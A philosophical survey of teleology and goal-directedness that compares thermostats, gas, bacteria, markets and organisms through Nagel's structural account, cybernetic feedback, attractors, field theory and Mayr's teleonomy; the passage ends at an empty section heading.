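# Teleology and goal-directedness in complex systems at different scales of description

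## What it means to attribute a goal to a system

Teleology, from the Greek *telos* (end or goal) and *logos* (account), is the explanation of something by the end or purpose it serves. Writers also use the word for the property of having such an end. "The heart beats in order to move blood" is a teleological explanation. In *Teleonomy*, Dresow and Love (2023) trace the debate over such explanations back to Plato, who attributed the order of nature to a craftsman with good ends in view, and to Aristotle, who found ends in living things themselves, in what each kind of animal needs for its way of life. Few people doubt that human beings have purposes, but it is harder to decide whether a system has them when it has no mind, or none that everyone would recognise.

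### Four cases

A thermostat switches a heater on when a room gets too cold and off when the room is warm enough. Many philosophers and engineers treat it as a clear example of a machine with a goal. Others reply that the goal belongs to whoever set the temperature, since nothing goes well or badly for the thermostat.

Gas released in one corner of a closed room spreads until it fills the room evenly, whichever corner it starts in. Few people would say that the gas has a goal. It is hard to define goal-directedness in a way that excludes the gas but still includes a thermostat.

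A bacterium in water where food is unevenly dissolved keeps veering off course, but on average it moves towards where there is more food. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) counts this among the standard examples of goal-directed behaviour, while acknowledging that a bacterium cannot literally "know" where it is going. People disagree about whether a bacterium needs an inner representation of food to have a goal, and about whether it has such a representation.

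In a wheat market, the price tends to settle near the level at which sellers offer as much as buyers want. Every trader has a purpose, but none needs to aim at that price. People who agree on every fact about the trading can still disagree about whether the market has a goal that none of its traders has, or whether the price settles there as a by-product of their separate purposes.

### Goals, functions and teleonomy

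In the loosest sense, a system is goal-directed when its behaviour tends towards some state or outcome, which is its goal. The main dispute is over what else goal-directedness requires. A goal differs from a function, which is what a part or trait is for. The function of a heart, for example, is to pump blood.

In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) uses a stag's antlers to distinguish functions from goals. We can sensibly ask what the antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are structures, and only behaviours, processes and the things that carry them out can have goals. Tugby observes in *Teleology* (2024) that a coat peg has a function but is far too simple to behave in a goal-directed way. Conversely, a whole system may have a goal that has no function, because the system doesn't contribute to anything larger that would give it one.

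A single behaviour can have a goal that differs from its function. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light show that the plankton respond to the light itself, so Wright took the goal of the movement to be a steady level of light. He took its function to be a steady supply of oxygen, which normally varies with sunlight. Okasha thinks the real benefit is more likely to be escape from predators. Wright's distinction still holds, because the plankton track light but benefit from something correlated with it.

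Teleonomy is purposive-looking organisation or behaviour in living things, explained without foresight or backward causation. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced "teleonomic" in 1958 so that his colleagues could describe end-directed systems without seeming to accept that ends produce their own causes. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr later reserved the word for processes and behaviours controlled by a program, whereas the molecular biologist Jacques Monod applied it to anatomy too. Dresow and Love conclude that it is basically a synonym for goal-directedness, with unclear boundaries. That seems right. The word rules out explanations that rely on foresight or backward causation, but it doesn't help determine whether a thermostat or a market has a goal.

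### The worry about backward causation

If we explain a bacterium's movement by the food it will reach a minute later, we appeal to a future event, which cannot cause a present one. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996) recounts Mayr's reasons why teleology remains controversial in biology. They include this problem and the suspicion that teleology tacitly assumes a special life-force or a mind where there is none.

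The standard answer is that something that exists beforehand causes goal-directed behavior. When a person walks to the kitchen for water, her present intention causes the walk, not the water she will drink later. Mayr gave the same role to an evolved program, a set of instructions in place before the process starts. Okasha doubts that genomes work much like programs, because gene activity varies so much with circumstances, but the standard answer does not depend on that comparison. In the thermostat, the present difference between the actual and chosen temperatures switches the heater, an arrangement engineers call feedback.

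Functions need a slightly different reply, because they are supposed to explain why a part is there. Dresow and Love appeal to the part's history. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and leave offspring, so there are hearts today. An effect of hearts therefore helps explain why hearts exist, even though every cause comes before its effect.

Tugby's further argument, perhaps the most decisive, is that a teleological statement can be true even if the end never arrives. A knife is for cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it. An event that never happens cannot cause anything in the present, so such statements do not depend on backward causation. They do, however, need some other basis. A salmon may swim towards a home stream that has dried up, and an account of goals must then explain what makes the stream its goal when its actual behaviour never gets it there.

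### Persistence and plasticity

Most attempts to recognise goals from the outside rely on persistence and plasticity. Persistence is returning to the path towards an end after a disturbance, and plasticity is reaching the same end from different starting points or by different paths. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate both with a student on her way to class. She shows persistence when she stops to greet a friend and then walks on to the lecture hall, and plasticity in being able to get there from either the dining hall or her room. A thrown ball has neither, because it stays off course if a gust of wind deflects it.

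Lee and McShea turned these descriptions into measurements and tried them on the bacterium *E. coli* and on a person following a trail of warmth. They measure persistence by how much more likely the thing is to move towards the goal than it would be by chance. They measure plasticity by how much a more distant start lengthens the route, compared with something that heads straight for the goal. The comparison with chance matters because an object wandering at random along a line or over an unbounded flat surface will eventually reach any given spot, so arriving there does not show that the spot was a goal. Both measures require many journeys, and both are matters of degree. They also apply to changes other than movement through physical space, such as the rise and fall of a room's temperature. Lee and McShea set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed; they offer the measures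 for systems that people already agree about.

That restraint is sensible, because the gas appears to pass the test. It evens out again if a fan stirs it, and it ends up the same if it starts in a different corner. The standard example in the literature is a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after every push. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, who did most to develop this approach, added conditions to exclude such cases. Tugby wonders why we shouldn't simply accept that the ball is goal-directed to a very low degree.

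Another problem with defining goals by persistence is that, as Okasha notes, people often pursue an aim briefly and then drop it. Someone who abandons a novel after a week still had the goal of writing it. Persistence and plasticity are therefore easier to accept as evidence of a goal than as a definition of it.

*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) uses a different criterion for goal-directed activity, which is that it can go wrong. Blood that clots in response to a wound does what the body requires, but blood can also clot when it should not and block an artery. It is hard to think of a case in which a gas spreads by mistake. A thermostat can fail, but that again raises the question of whose standard it has failed to meet.

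### Boundaries, microstates and macrostates

Any claim about a system depends on its boundary, the line an observer draws between the system and its surroundings. The walls of the room are the obvious boundary for the gas, but an observer could also draw the line around the left half of the room, and molecules would then keep entering and leaving the system. The choice matters more for the thermostat, because the device alone is little more than a switch that responds to warmth and holds a temperature steady only together with the heater and the room.

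The scale of description is how fine or coarse the variables used to describe a system are. At the finest scale, classical physics describes a gas by its microstate, the exact position and momentum of every molecule. This takes six numbers per molecule, far too many to write down for a real room. A macrostate is a group of microstates treated as one, and for a gas it corresponds to measurable properties such as temperature, pressure and volume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) describes each microstate as belonging to exactly one macrostate, while a macrostate covers many microstates. Swapping two identical molecules, for example, changes the microstate but not the macrostate. Coarse-graining means simplifying a description by treating many detailed states as one.

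Lecture slides from Michigan State University illustrate the idea with a container divided into two equal halves, where only the half each molecule is in is recorded. Four molecules can then be arranged in 16 ways. Coarse-graining further, to just the number of molecules on the left, leaves five macrostates. These have 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 molecules on the left and cover 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 arrangements respectively. For 100 molecules there are about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> arrangements. Only one has every molecule on the left, while about 96 per cent have between 40 and 60 there. If all arrangements are equally likely, a roughly even spread is therefore likely, and by the law of large numbers it becomes more likely as the number of molecules grows.

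Counting does not explain why the gas moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes the objection that the count would pick out the same final state even if no molecule ever moved. The laws of motion do not single out a direction either, since they also allow the reverse of any process they allow. A film of a few molecules looks just as plausible when played backwards, but a film of the whole room does not. The one-way movement that makes the gas seem to be heading somewhere is visible only in the coarse description.

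### Coarser is not the same as higher

The common claim that goals appear "at a higher level" can mean two different things. It can refer to a change of scale, in which the same object is described in less detail. The microstate and macrostate of a gas, for example, both describe the whole gas. It can also refer to a change in level of composition, which moves from a part to the whole that contains it, as from a molecule to the gas, or from a cell to an organ to an organism.

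Eronen's *Levels of Organization* (2015) quotes a classic list of compositional levels that the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam drew up in 1958: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Size usually increases along such a list, which is probably why people confuse size with compositional level. But a single nerve cell running from the spine to the foot can be about a metre long, several times the length of the heart, an organ made of very many cells. Eronen argues that "scale" and "composition" are better terms for everything "level" is used to describe. Potochnik and McGill's *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization* (2012) likewise proposes scale as a substitute for universal, discrete levels.

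A claim about goals can compare a whole with its parts, or it can compare two descriptions of the same system. A biologist who reports that an organism has a goal that its cells lack is making the first kind of comparison. If she reports that the organism's behaviour looks purposeful only when averaged over an hour, she is making the second. Evidence for one claim may have no bearing on the other. The distinction also applies to the wheat market, where a trader is part of the market and a monthly average is a coarser description of the price.

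### Three questions that come apart

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the system has a goal, whether calling it goal-directed helps explain it, and whether anyone can predict its overall behaviour.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, distinguish whether a system has a goal from whether it is useful to explain the system in terms of one. They regard the heart as a poor candidate for having a goal because it cannot keep itself going outside the body. But it is still useful to explain that the heart is for pumping blood, since the full mechanical account would fill a book. A bacterium is a good candidate by their test, but a biologist can describe how it regulates its genes without mentioning goals.

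Predictability is also different from having a goal, so correctly forecasting where a system will end up is, on its own, weak evidence that the system was trying to get there. Anyone can predict that the gas will fill the room without attributing a goal to it. A person who keeps changing her mind is very hard to predict, even though she has plenty of goals. The bacterium falls in between, because its path is erratic from moment to moment but its average drift is predictable.

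These questions have five competing answers. For Nagel and those who followed him, goals are facts about a system's behaviour and physical structure, whether or not the system is alive. A narrower view is that only things that maintain themselves or that natural selection has shaped have goals. The biologist Michael Levin and others attribute goals more broadly, to cells, tissues, colonies and groups, each with goals of its own. On the view associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, attributing a goal means adopting a description, and the test of the description is how well it predicts and explains. The fifth view is that a dependable statistical regularity, such as the even spread of a gas, is itself a kind of purpose.

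## The view that goals are facts about behaviour and physical structure

Nagel held that goals are facts about behaviour and physical structure. On this view, a system can have a goal even if nobody designed it, uses it or thinks about it. The modern version of the view grew out of weapons research. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow spent part of the Second World War trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the difference between the present state and an intended one.

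### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, defined purpose in terms of observable behaviour. They proposed studying any object through the changes it produces in its surroundings and the outside events that change it. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it and passive otherwise, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to another object or event. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback, which also controls a thermostat.

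Many machines fail this test. A clock serves a purpose, but its movement has no final condition to reach. Someone can use a gun to pursue a goal, but can also fire it at random. A torpedo that steers itself towards a ship passes, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call its purpose intrinsic.

Their main illustration is a machine that chases a moving light. The reading on its light sensor depends on how far the machine is pointing away from the light, and this error sets the steering. Each turn changes the reading, which sets the next turn. The feedback is negative because each correction opposes the error. Positive feedback, as in some electrical amplifiers, adds to the original signal.

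Whether such a loop succeeds depends on how strongly it corrects errors. Suppose the machine corrects its heading once a second, turning through *k* times the error it detects, so that an error *e* becomes (1 − *k*)*e*. If it starts 10 degrees off and *k* is 0.5, the error shrinks to 5 degrees, then 2.5. If *k* is 1.5, the machine overshoots each time but still settles, as the error goes from 10 to −5 to 2.5. If *k* is 2.5, the error goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5, so the machine swings more and more widely and misses the light.

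Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same growing swings in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, his hand shakes more and more as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. One strength of this account is that it describes the failures of a machine and of a patient in the same terms.

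"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the strike is too fast for the snake to correct its aim on the way. Yet the paper also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two statements are compatible only if a signal from the frog before the strike is enough to meet that requirement.

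### Nagel's definition

The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff, in 1950, and later Nagel wanted a definition of goal-directedness that would not depend on feedback or any other particular mechanism. Sommerhoff's central idea was "directive correlation", a match between what a system does and what its circumstances require. The match must be more than a coincidence. If the circumstances had been different, within limits, the system would have responded differently, in a way that still led to the same outcome.

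Nagel wanted an account of goal-directedness that covered people, other organisms and machines. Okasha reports that Nagel refused to define goals by their likeness to intentions, because nothing in a tadpole turning into a frog much resembles a belief or a desire. Nagel also rejected Mayr's appeal to an inner program. On his "system-property" view, whether a system is goal-directed depends on how its parts respond to one another.

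In Tugby's formal version of the definition, a system S has parts A, B, C and so on, each of which can be in various states, and S is in some distinctive state G. Nagel calls a change in one part a primary variation if it would take S out of G were the other parts to stay as they were. S is goal-directed towards G if, when a primary variation occurs, the other parts change so that S stays in G or returns to it. Systems that can compensate for a wider range of primary variations are more goal-directed.

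Nagel's main example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. Bedau (1992) retells it in *Goal-directed systems and the good* with simplified physiology, in which the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. Suppose, with invented units, that each normally moves 2 units an hour, so the level holds steady. If the animal drinks and the level rises, the kidneys remove 4 units an hour and the muscles release only 1, so the blood loses 3 units an hour until the level is back to normal. If the animal sweats heavily, the kidneys drop to 1 and the muscles rise to 4, so the blood gains 3 units an hour. A primary variation would be a jump in the kidneys' rate from 2 to 4 when there is no excess water to remove. The blood would then keep losing water unless the muscles' rate also rose to 4.

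This description mentions no purposes, and Nagel thought it was complete. He held that teleological and causal explanations differ mainly in emphasis. A teleological explanation starts from the steady level and identifies what contributes to it, while a causal explanation starts from the conditions and traces their effects.

### Keeping the marble out

Under the definition so far, a marble in a bowl is goal-directed. If Nagel counted the marble, he would have to count nearly every process that settles into an equilibrium, and the term "goal-directed" would no longer distinguish anything. He therefore added Sommerhoff's condition that the variables governing the system must be "orthogonal", or independent, meaning that the laws of nature allow any value of one variable to occur with any value of the others.

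The blood passes this test because the laws of nature allow the kidneys to work fast while the muscles release water fast, slowly or not at all, so the body's organisation has to match the two rates. The marble fails it. At a small distance *x* from the bottom of a round bowl of radius *R*, gravity pulls the marble back with a force of about *mgx*/*R*, where *m* is the marble's mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The laws of mechanics allow only one value of the force for any given *x*, so the correction already matches the displacement and the system has nothing to coordinate.

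Nagel allowed dependence that the system itself brings about and ruled out only dependence that comes from the laws of nature alone. This answers the possible objection that in a healthy body the water level also fixes how fast the kidneys work. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine and close its steam valve as they spread. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so the two go together only because someone has linked them.

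Bedau replies that a bowl is also a kind of link. If the bowl is smashed, nothing pushes the marble back to where it was, so the match between displacement and correction depends on the bowl's structure as well as on mechanics. He tries other readings of the condition, and each fails. If it requires only two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the length of the band. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum over a magnet qualifies. If those forces must also coordinate with each other, the kidneys and muscles don't qualify, since each responds only to the water in the blood. Requiring the disturbance to be independent of the correction would exclude every goal-directed system that works properly. Requiring an indirect causal connection doesn't help either. Bedau imagines a pendulum whose length depends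 on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it is no more goal-directed than a plain one.

Even if orthogonality did exclude the marble, it would make goal-directedness depend on which laws scientists know. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, notes that Nagel accepted this as an honest reflection of the state of science. He also quotes an earlier passage in which Nagel recalls that before Newton people regarded falling bodies as goal-directed, each seeking its natural place. Although Nagel was the leading defender of the view that goals are facts about structure, he went on to ask whether classifying a system as goal-directed might often depend on the observer's perspective.

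### Goals as attractors

Dynamical systems theory provides another way to state the view. An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that a system approaches from all sufficiently similar states. Its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. Plasticity then means that the basin contains many starting points, and persistence means that the system returns to the attractor after any push too small to move it out of the basin. A larger push may move the system into another basin, where it heads for a different end.

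With a little friction, the bottom of the bowl is an attractor too. This version of the view therefore also requires the system to be far from equilibrium, meaning it needs a continuing flow of energy or matter to stay as it is. A mammal burns food to run its kidneys and stops regulating itself when it dies, whereas the marble can rest at the bottom for ever without any supply. Rosenblueth and colleagues already had a similar requirement, since they counted only active behaviour as purposeful and the marble does not supply its own energy. Rosenblueth and his colleague Wiener seem to have dropped this requirement by 1950, when, as Tugby notes, they offered a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples of purposeful behaviour.

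On the attractor version, a pendulum clock would have the goal of swinging at a certain width but not the goal of showing the right time, which is its function. A weight or spring feeds the clock energy, and if someone nudges the pendulum, it soon returns to its usual width of swing. That width is an attractor far from equilibrium. The time on the dial is not an attractor, because a clock that falls five minutes behind stays five minutes behind. For this reason, McShea and Babcock deny that an old mechanical watch is goal-directed. The result is odd but not absurd, since goals and functions can differ.

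The vortex above a bath drain is a harder case. It lasts only while water flows through it, and it forms again after someone stirs the water. Bedau uses it to make a different point, that the water sustains the vortex but is not good for it in the way that water is good for a plant. He thinks all the structural definitions leave out this kind of benefit. To illustrate, he imagines an animal whose organ of balance consists of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The marble moves exactly as it would in any other bowl, but it is part of a goal-directed system because its movement benefits the animal.

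Nagel's supporters could reply that the goal belongs to the whole animal, whose structure is much more elaborate than the bowl's. Bedau answers that a bowl-like system could be part of an elaborate solar system without acquiring a goal. That shows complexity isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out a more specific structural difference. The animal uses the marble's position to correct its posture, and the solar system does nothing comparable. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, goes further than Bedau and argues that the cybernetic account leaves out the agent to whom the goal belongs. Neither criticism refutes the position of someone who accepts that a torpedo has a goal even though nothing is good or bad for it.

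### Missing goals and multiple goals

Another objection concerns goals that a system cannot reach, like the salmon's dried-up home stream. A cat crouches for an hour at a mouse hole, but the mouse has died. The cat's goal is to catch a mouse, yet it receives no signal from one. Catching a mouse is not an attractor either, since nothing in the actual situation leads there. Persistence and plasticity require a goal that the system can approach, and the cat cannot approach this one.

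One reply appeals to what would happen in other circumstances, for example that the cat would pounce if a mouse came out. Tugby tests this reply on a dog that is trapped in a cave and pawing at a door. The dog's goal is to get out, so presumably it would leave if the door opened. But suppose it is freezing outside, and the dog feels the cold on its nose and decides to stay. Then it is false that the dog would leave if the door opened, even though it did want to leave. Adding "provided that its goal does not change" makes the definition of a goal circular. Adding "in ideal conditions" does little better, since we need to know the dog's goal to tell which conditions are ideal.

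Tugby also asks what makes such conditionals true. If the answer is that the dog wants to leave, the conditional follows from the goal and so cannot define it. This problem is serious when the account is applied to dogs, but less so for torpedoes, because an engineer can explain from the wiring alone why a torpedo would have turned if the ship had turned.

Other defenders say that the system contains a representation of its goal. A thermostat's dial can stand for 20 degrees even if the heater is broken and the room never reaches that temperature. Many philosophers find it absurd that a thermostat represents anything, although Okasha thinks the general idea is promising. Some animals do seem to compare an inner state that stands for the goal with their actual state, and then act to reduce the difference. The claim that a tadpole's genes represent a frog in the same sense is much more controversial.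 On this view, goals can still be physical facts, but they can no longer be identified from behaviour alone.

It is also hard to say which of several possible goals a system has. The cat at the mouse hole would probably accept a bowl of cream instead. Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who sometimes cried at night without waking his parents. He may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and we can't tell which from behaviour that never reached its goal. If two outcomes normally occur together, an experimenter can sometimes separate them, as the experiments with artificial light did for the plankton, but only if the system can be made to reach those outcomes. A designer's intentions don't determine a machine's goals either. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon might pursue targets its designer never intended.

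### Direction from a larger field

Nagel looked for the source of goal-directedness in the arrangement of a system's parts. In their field theory, McShea and Babcock keep persistence and plasticity as the signs of goal-directedness but look for its source outside the thing that has the goal. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) describes a small entity inside a larger structure, called a field. The field directs the entity, while local disturbances push the entity off course. Mechanisms inside the entity, such as motors, muscles or genes, carry out the movement but, on this theory, do not direct it.

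A homing torpedo, for example, follows the noise of a ship, which spreads through a region of water much larger than the torpedo. Everywhere in that region, the sound carries information about where the ship is. If a current pushes the torpedo aside, the torpedo is still inside the sound field and can correct its course, which is persistence. It can also find the ship from any starting point in the field, which is plasticity. A collision between billiard balls allows neither, because the contact is over in an instant and cannot guide the balls afterwards.

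Similarly, McShea and Babcock argue that a cell in an embryo cannot determine its location in the body from its own genes. In an early fruit fly embryo, cells together produce gradients of messenger RNA, which carries copies of genetic instructions. These gradients span the whole embryo, and their varying strength guides where the segments, head and limbs form. A migrating cell that strays is still inside such a gradient. Each cell contributes only a small amount of the RNA, and no single contribution contains the pattern that guides all the cells.

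The best experimental example is the dung beetle, which rolls its ball of dung straight away from the pile so that other beetles cannot steal it. Researchers fitted some beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the night sky. Those beetles lost their way, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to straight lines. A study of only the beetle's nerves and muscles would have missed this dependence on the sky. Babcock and McShea advise anyone who sees persistent behaviour to look for a large external structure that guides it.

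In each of these cases, a field guides an entity physically smaller than itself. The theory calls the field "upper-level" in the sense that it is larger than the entity and encloses it. The entity need not be part of the field. A torpedo, for example, is inside a sound field but is not a component of it. The relation also differs from that between a fine and a coarse description. "External" is relative to the guided entity, so the gradients in an embryo are external to the cells they guide even though they are inside the embryo.

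A field can be made up of things much smaller than what it directs. Caribou, for example, migrate partly to get away from mosquitoes. The mosquitoes of arctic Alaska weigh about 96 million pounds in total at their summer peak, and they can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from one caribou. Babcock and McShea argue that at this density the mosquito population as a whole, rather than any single insect, directs the herd. The population acts like a chemical gradient, and the caribou move towards areas with fewer mosquitoes.

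The claim that only the field directs seems too strong, however. The Milky Way would guide a beetle towards the dung pile just as well as away from it. Two sea turtles in the same magnetic field can head for different beaches, and an engineer could rewire a torpedo so that it fled from the noise of ships. In each case the field provides information about direction, but something inside the entity determines which direction is the right one. Field theory explains very well how an entity stays on course but less well why that course is its goal, so Nagel's attention to internal structure still seems necessary.

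### How much freedom an entity needs

McShea also argues that a guided entity is partly free to wander under the influence of local causes, and that persistence and plasticity appear when this freedom is in balance with direction. A bead on a wire can't stray, so it has nothing to recover from, while a speck of dust drifting at random strays constantly and never gets back on course. The bacterium from the first section is somewhere in between. If each of its steps had a 0.6 probability of being towards food, about 40 of every 100 would go the wrong way, but it would still end up about 20 steps nearer on average.

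This conflicts with Lee and McShea's proposed measure of persistence, which compares movement towards the goal with chance. On that measure, the score rises as the probability of moving towards the goal goes from 0.5 to 1, so an entity that never goes wrong scores highest. A torpedo also doesn't seem less goal-directed because its steering is excellent. The claim about balance is more convincing if freedom means having other routes available. The bead has only one route and cannot find another if the wire breaks, whereas a good torpedo can reach the ship by many routes, even though it rarely strays.

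### Marbles and falling rocks

In field theory, the marble in a bowl that Nagel tried hard to exclude is goal-directed to a very small degree, because the gravitational field surrounds it and directs it to the bottom from any side. The same goes for a rock that tumbles down a hillside, bounces off a tree and carries on down. Nagel had used falling bodies as an example of things people stopped calling goal-directed once physics improved, but field theory in effect classes them as goal-directed again, at the lowest degree.

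How goal-directed a system is depends on how many levels of direction it has. The marble is a uniform object directed by one field. A bacterium is inside a food gradient and also has some internal structure, with larger parts directing smaller ones. A dung beetle has many such levels, and several systems running in parallel, including those for finding its way, avoiding obstacles and regulating its hormones. McShea and Babcock also count a hurricane as goal-directed, because it keeps its form while guided by a huge mass of warm, moist air. They see no sharp line between living and non-living things, and think intermediate degrees of goal-directedness are worth studying because life must have passed through them.

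This partly answers Nagel's complaint that a definition that includes the marble would include almost everything. Field theory still excludes a mechanical watch. It also excludes a thrown ball with respect to its original path, but not with respect to reaching the ground, where the ball is like the tumbling rock. Whether the ball counts as goal-directed therefore depends on which outcome the observer has in mind. The gas in a closed room is harder to classify. The room's walls surround the molecules and turn them back, as a solid field might, but do not steer them towards an even spread.

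A more serious difficulty concerns degrees of goal-directedness. Nagel ranks systems by the range of disturbances they can make up for, while McShea and Babcock rank them by how many levels they have, and the two rankings can differ. A marble in a deep bowl returns reliably from almost any push, often by a more direct route than a bacterium takes towards food. The marble would score high on behaviour alone, and it counts as "minimal" only because it is so simple inside. But persistence and plasticity were supposed to be the signs of goal-directedness, and the number of levels is a separate consideration. Bedau's pendulums suggest that it may be the wrong one, since making a pendulum more complicated did not seem to give it a goal.

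It therefore seems better to say that the marble shows the signs of goal-directedness but lacks the interesting explanation for them. Whether we say it has a tiny goal or none is partly a matter of definition. An inclusive definition makes it easier to compare marbles, hurricanes and bacteria, while a strict one makes it easier to ask what bacteria have that marbles lack.

### Human intentions

Human intentions seem to be the hardest case for a theory that places the source of direction outside the goal-directed entity. A person may decide to clear the pine cones from her garden, stop for a snack, read a text message, and still go out to clear them. Something in her head seems to keep her on course, since no field around her directs her to the pine cones.

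Field theory's answer is that a field must be external to the entity it guides, but that entity need not be the whole person. Babcock and McShea include wants and intentions among the structures that can act as fields. The want to clear the garden would then be a large-scale brain state that guides smaller things, such as particular thoughts and movements. These can wander, as when she stops for the snack, but the want remains and brings them back. Following the philosopher David Hume, McShea and Babcock add that a thought has no force of its own, whereas a want pushes towards action. They expect many other animals to have wants too.

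This proposal would also help with the cat at the empty mouse hole, since its want exists even though the mouse does not. But it is much more speculative than the account of torpedoes or beetles. Researchers can detect the sound field and the Milky Way, and can block them to see what happens. McShea and Babcock say only that neural fields might be involved in wanting, and a comparable experiment would have to disturb such a field while leaving the smaller processes inside it intact.

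Even a successful experiment would not settle what makes a particular brain state a want for a mouse rather than for a bowl of cream. A ship's noise leads to the ship because the ship produces it, but the dead mouse produces nothing. Defenders of field theory, like defenders of inner representation, need to explain how a state inside the cat can be about a mouse that no longer exists.

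## The view that goals require self-maintenance or natural selection

If the cat at the empty mouse hole is after a mouse, something besides its present movements and surroundings has to make that true. Okasha concludes from such cases that behaviour leaves too many possible goals open, and that it is better to look inside the system. Some biologists and philosophers explain the cat's goal by the natural selection that shaped its ancestors, others by the way its body keeps itself alive now. Either approach would also rule out a goal for the marble in the bowl, which has no ancestors and does nothing to keep itself going.

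### Mayr's classification

Mayr thought that people used "teleological" for five different sets of phenomena, and that nobody could explain any of them without first separating them. In an interview for Web of Stories, he described the kind he called teleomatic. A dropped stone falls to the floor, and a red-hot piece of iron brought indoors cools to room temperature. Both processes have an end point, but only because of universal laws such as those of gravitation and thermodynamics. The marble and the gas that spreads through a closed room also belong in this category.

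Teleonomic processes also have an end point, but an evolved program guides them to it. The examples Okasha lists from Mayr include the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, a bacterium's movement towards oxygen and a salmon's return to its home stream. A closed program contains only inherited instructions, while an open one can also take in what the animal learns. The salmon presumably needs an open program, since its genes cannot specify which stream it will hatch in.

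Mayr's third category is purposive behaviour, in which an animal mentally represents what it is trying to achieve. He thought it common among mammals and birds. The fourth is adapted features, such as the heart. Mayr thought "teleological" was the wrong word for these, because they are structures that carry out teleonomic processes, not processes themselves. The fifth is cosmic teleology, the idea that the universe as a whole is heading towards an end, which Mayr rejected. Menno Hulswit criticises Mayr's theory from the standpoint of the philosopher Charles Peirce, who thought it a serious error to deny final causes.

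Mayr accepted that feedback makes many teleonomic processes more accurate, but he attributed their goal-directedness to the program that starts them, not to feedback. This helps explain how the salmon can seek a stream that has dried up, because the salmon's program and memory exist whether or not the stream does. The wheat market's movement towards a settled price does not fit any of Mayr's categories, which he designed for biology. Each trader behaves purposively, but no evolved program has that price as its end point, and no universal law fixes it.

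### Nagel's objections to programs

Nagel found the idea of an open program obscure. He also thought Mayr's definition was too broad, since the knee reflex is programmed but hardly seems goal-directed. Mayr tried to exclude automatic processes, but Nagel replied that doing so consistently would also exclude the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include. Nagel's main objection was that we cannot observe the program that controls a process, so we must judge whether the process has a goal in some other way. He thought we do so from its behaviour.

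Okasha rejects the main objection to the program view because it confuses what makes something goal-directed with how we find out that it is. People recognised gold by its colour and weight long before anyone knew about its atoms, but its atoms are what make it gold. Okasha still rejects the program view, because he doubts that genomes work much like programs, and he thinks the same doubt applies to open programs. He would keep Mayr's idea that goal-directed processes share something internal, but he thinks an inner representation of the goal is a better candidate than a program.

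### Explaining behaviour by its results

Larry Wright, whose plankton example appeared in the first section, also looked to the causes of behaviour but did not require a program. On his analysis, a behaviour has a certain goal if it tends to bring about that result and occurs because it tends to do so. The marble fails this test because it rolls due to its weight and the slope, not because rolling tends to take it to the bottom. The cat passes even though the mouse is dead, since it crouches at mouse holes because crouching there tends to get it mice.

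Wright's formula for functions is similar. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. The philosopher Christopher Boorse objected that this counts too many things as functions. In one of his examples, a hose in a laboratory leaks poisonous gas, which knocks out the scientist before he can mend the leak. The leak meets both conditions, since it is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the leak, but releasing gas is not its function.

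Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and other philosophers avoided such cases with the "selected effects" view, on which the function of a trait is whatever effect led natural selection to favour earlier copies of it. The leak has no function because it does not descend from earlier leaks that spread by knocking out scientists. The view also explains how a part can fail, since a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. One objection is that the physician William Harvey correctly identified what the heart does more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan replied that she was explaining a term in modern evolutionary theory, not analysing what people had always meant by "function".

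The plankton example shows that a history of selection does not by itself identify a goal. An experimenter could put the plankton in a tank with a lamp and no predators and discover that they stay at a steady light level, without knowing how this benefited their ancestors.

Wright thought that a function could also be a later consequence of reaching the goal, but Okasha finds this less clear. Suppose an animal hunts, catches its prey and gets nourishment from it. If nourishment helped its ancestors to survive, then so did catching prey, and which of the two we call the function of hunting is partly a matter of convention. The goal and the function are more clearly different when they are only correlated, as light and danger are for the plankton.

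### An organism without ancestors

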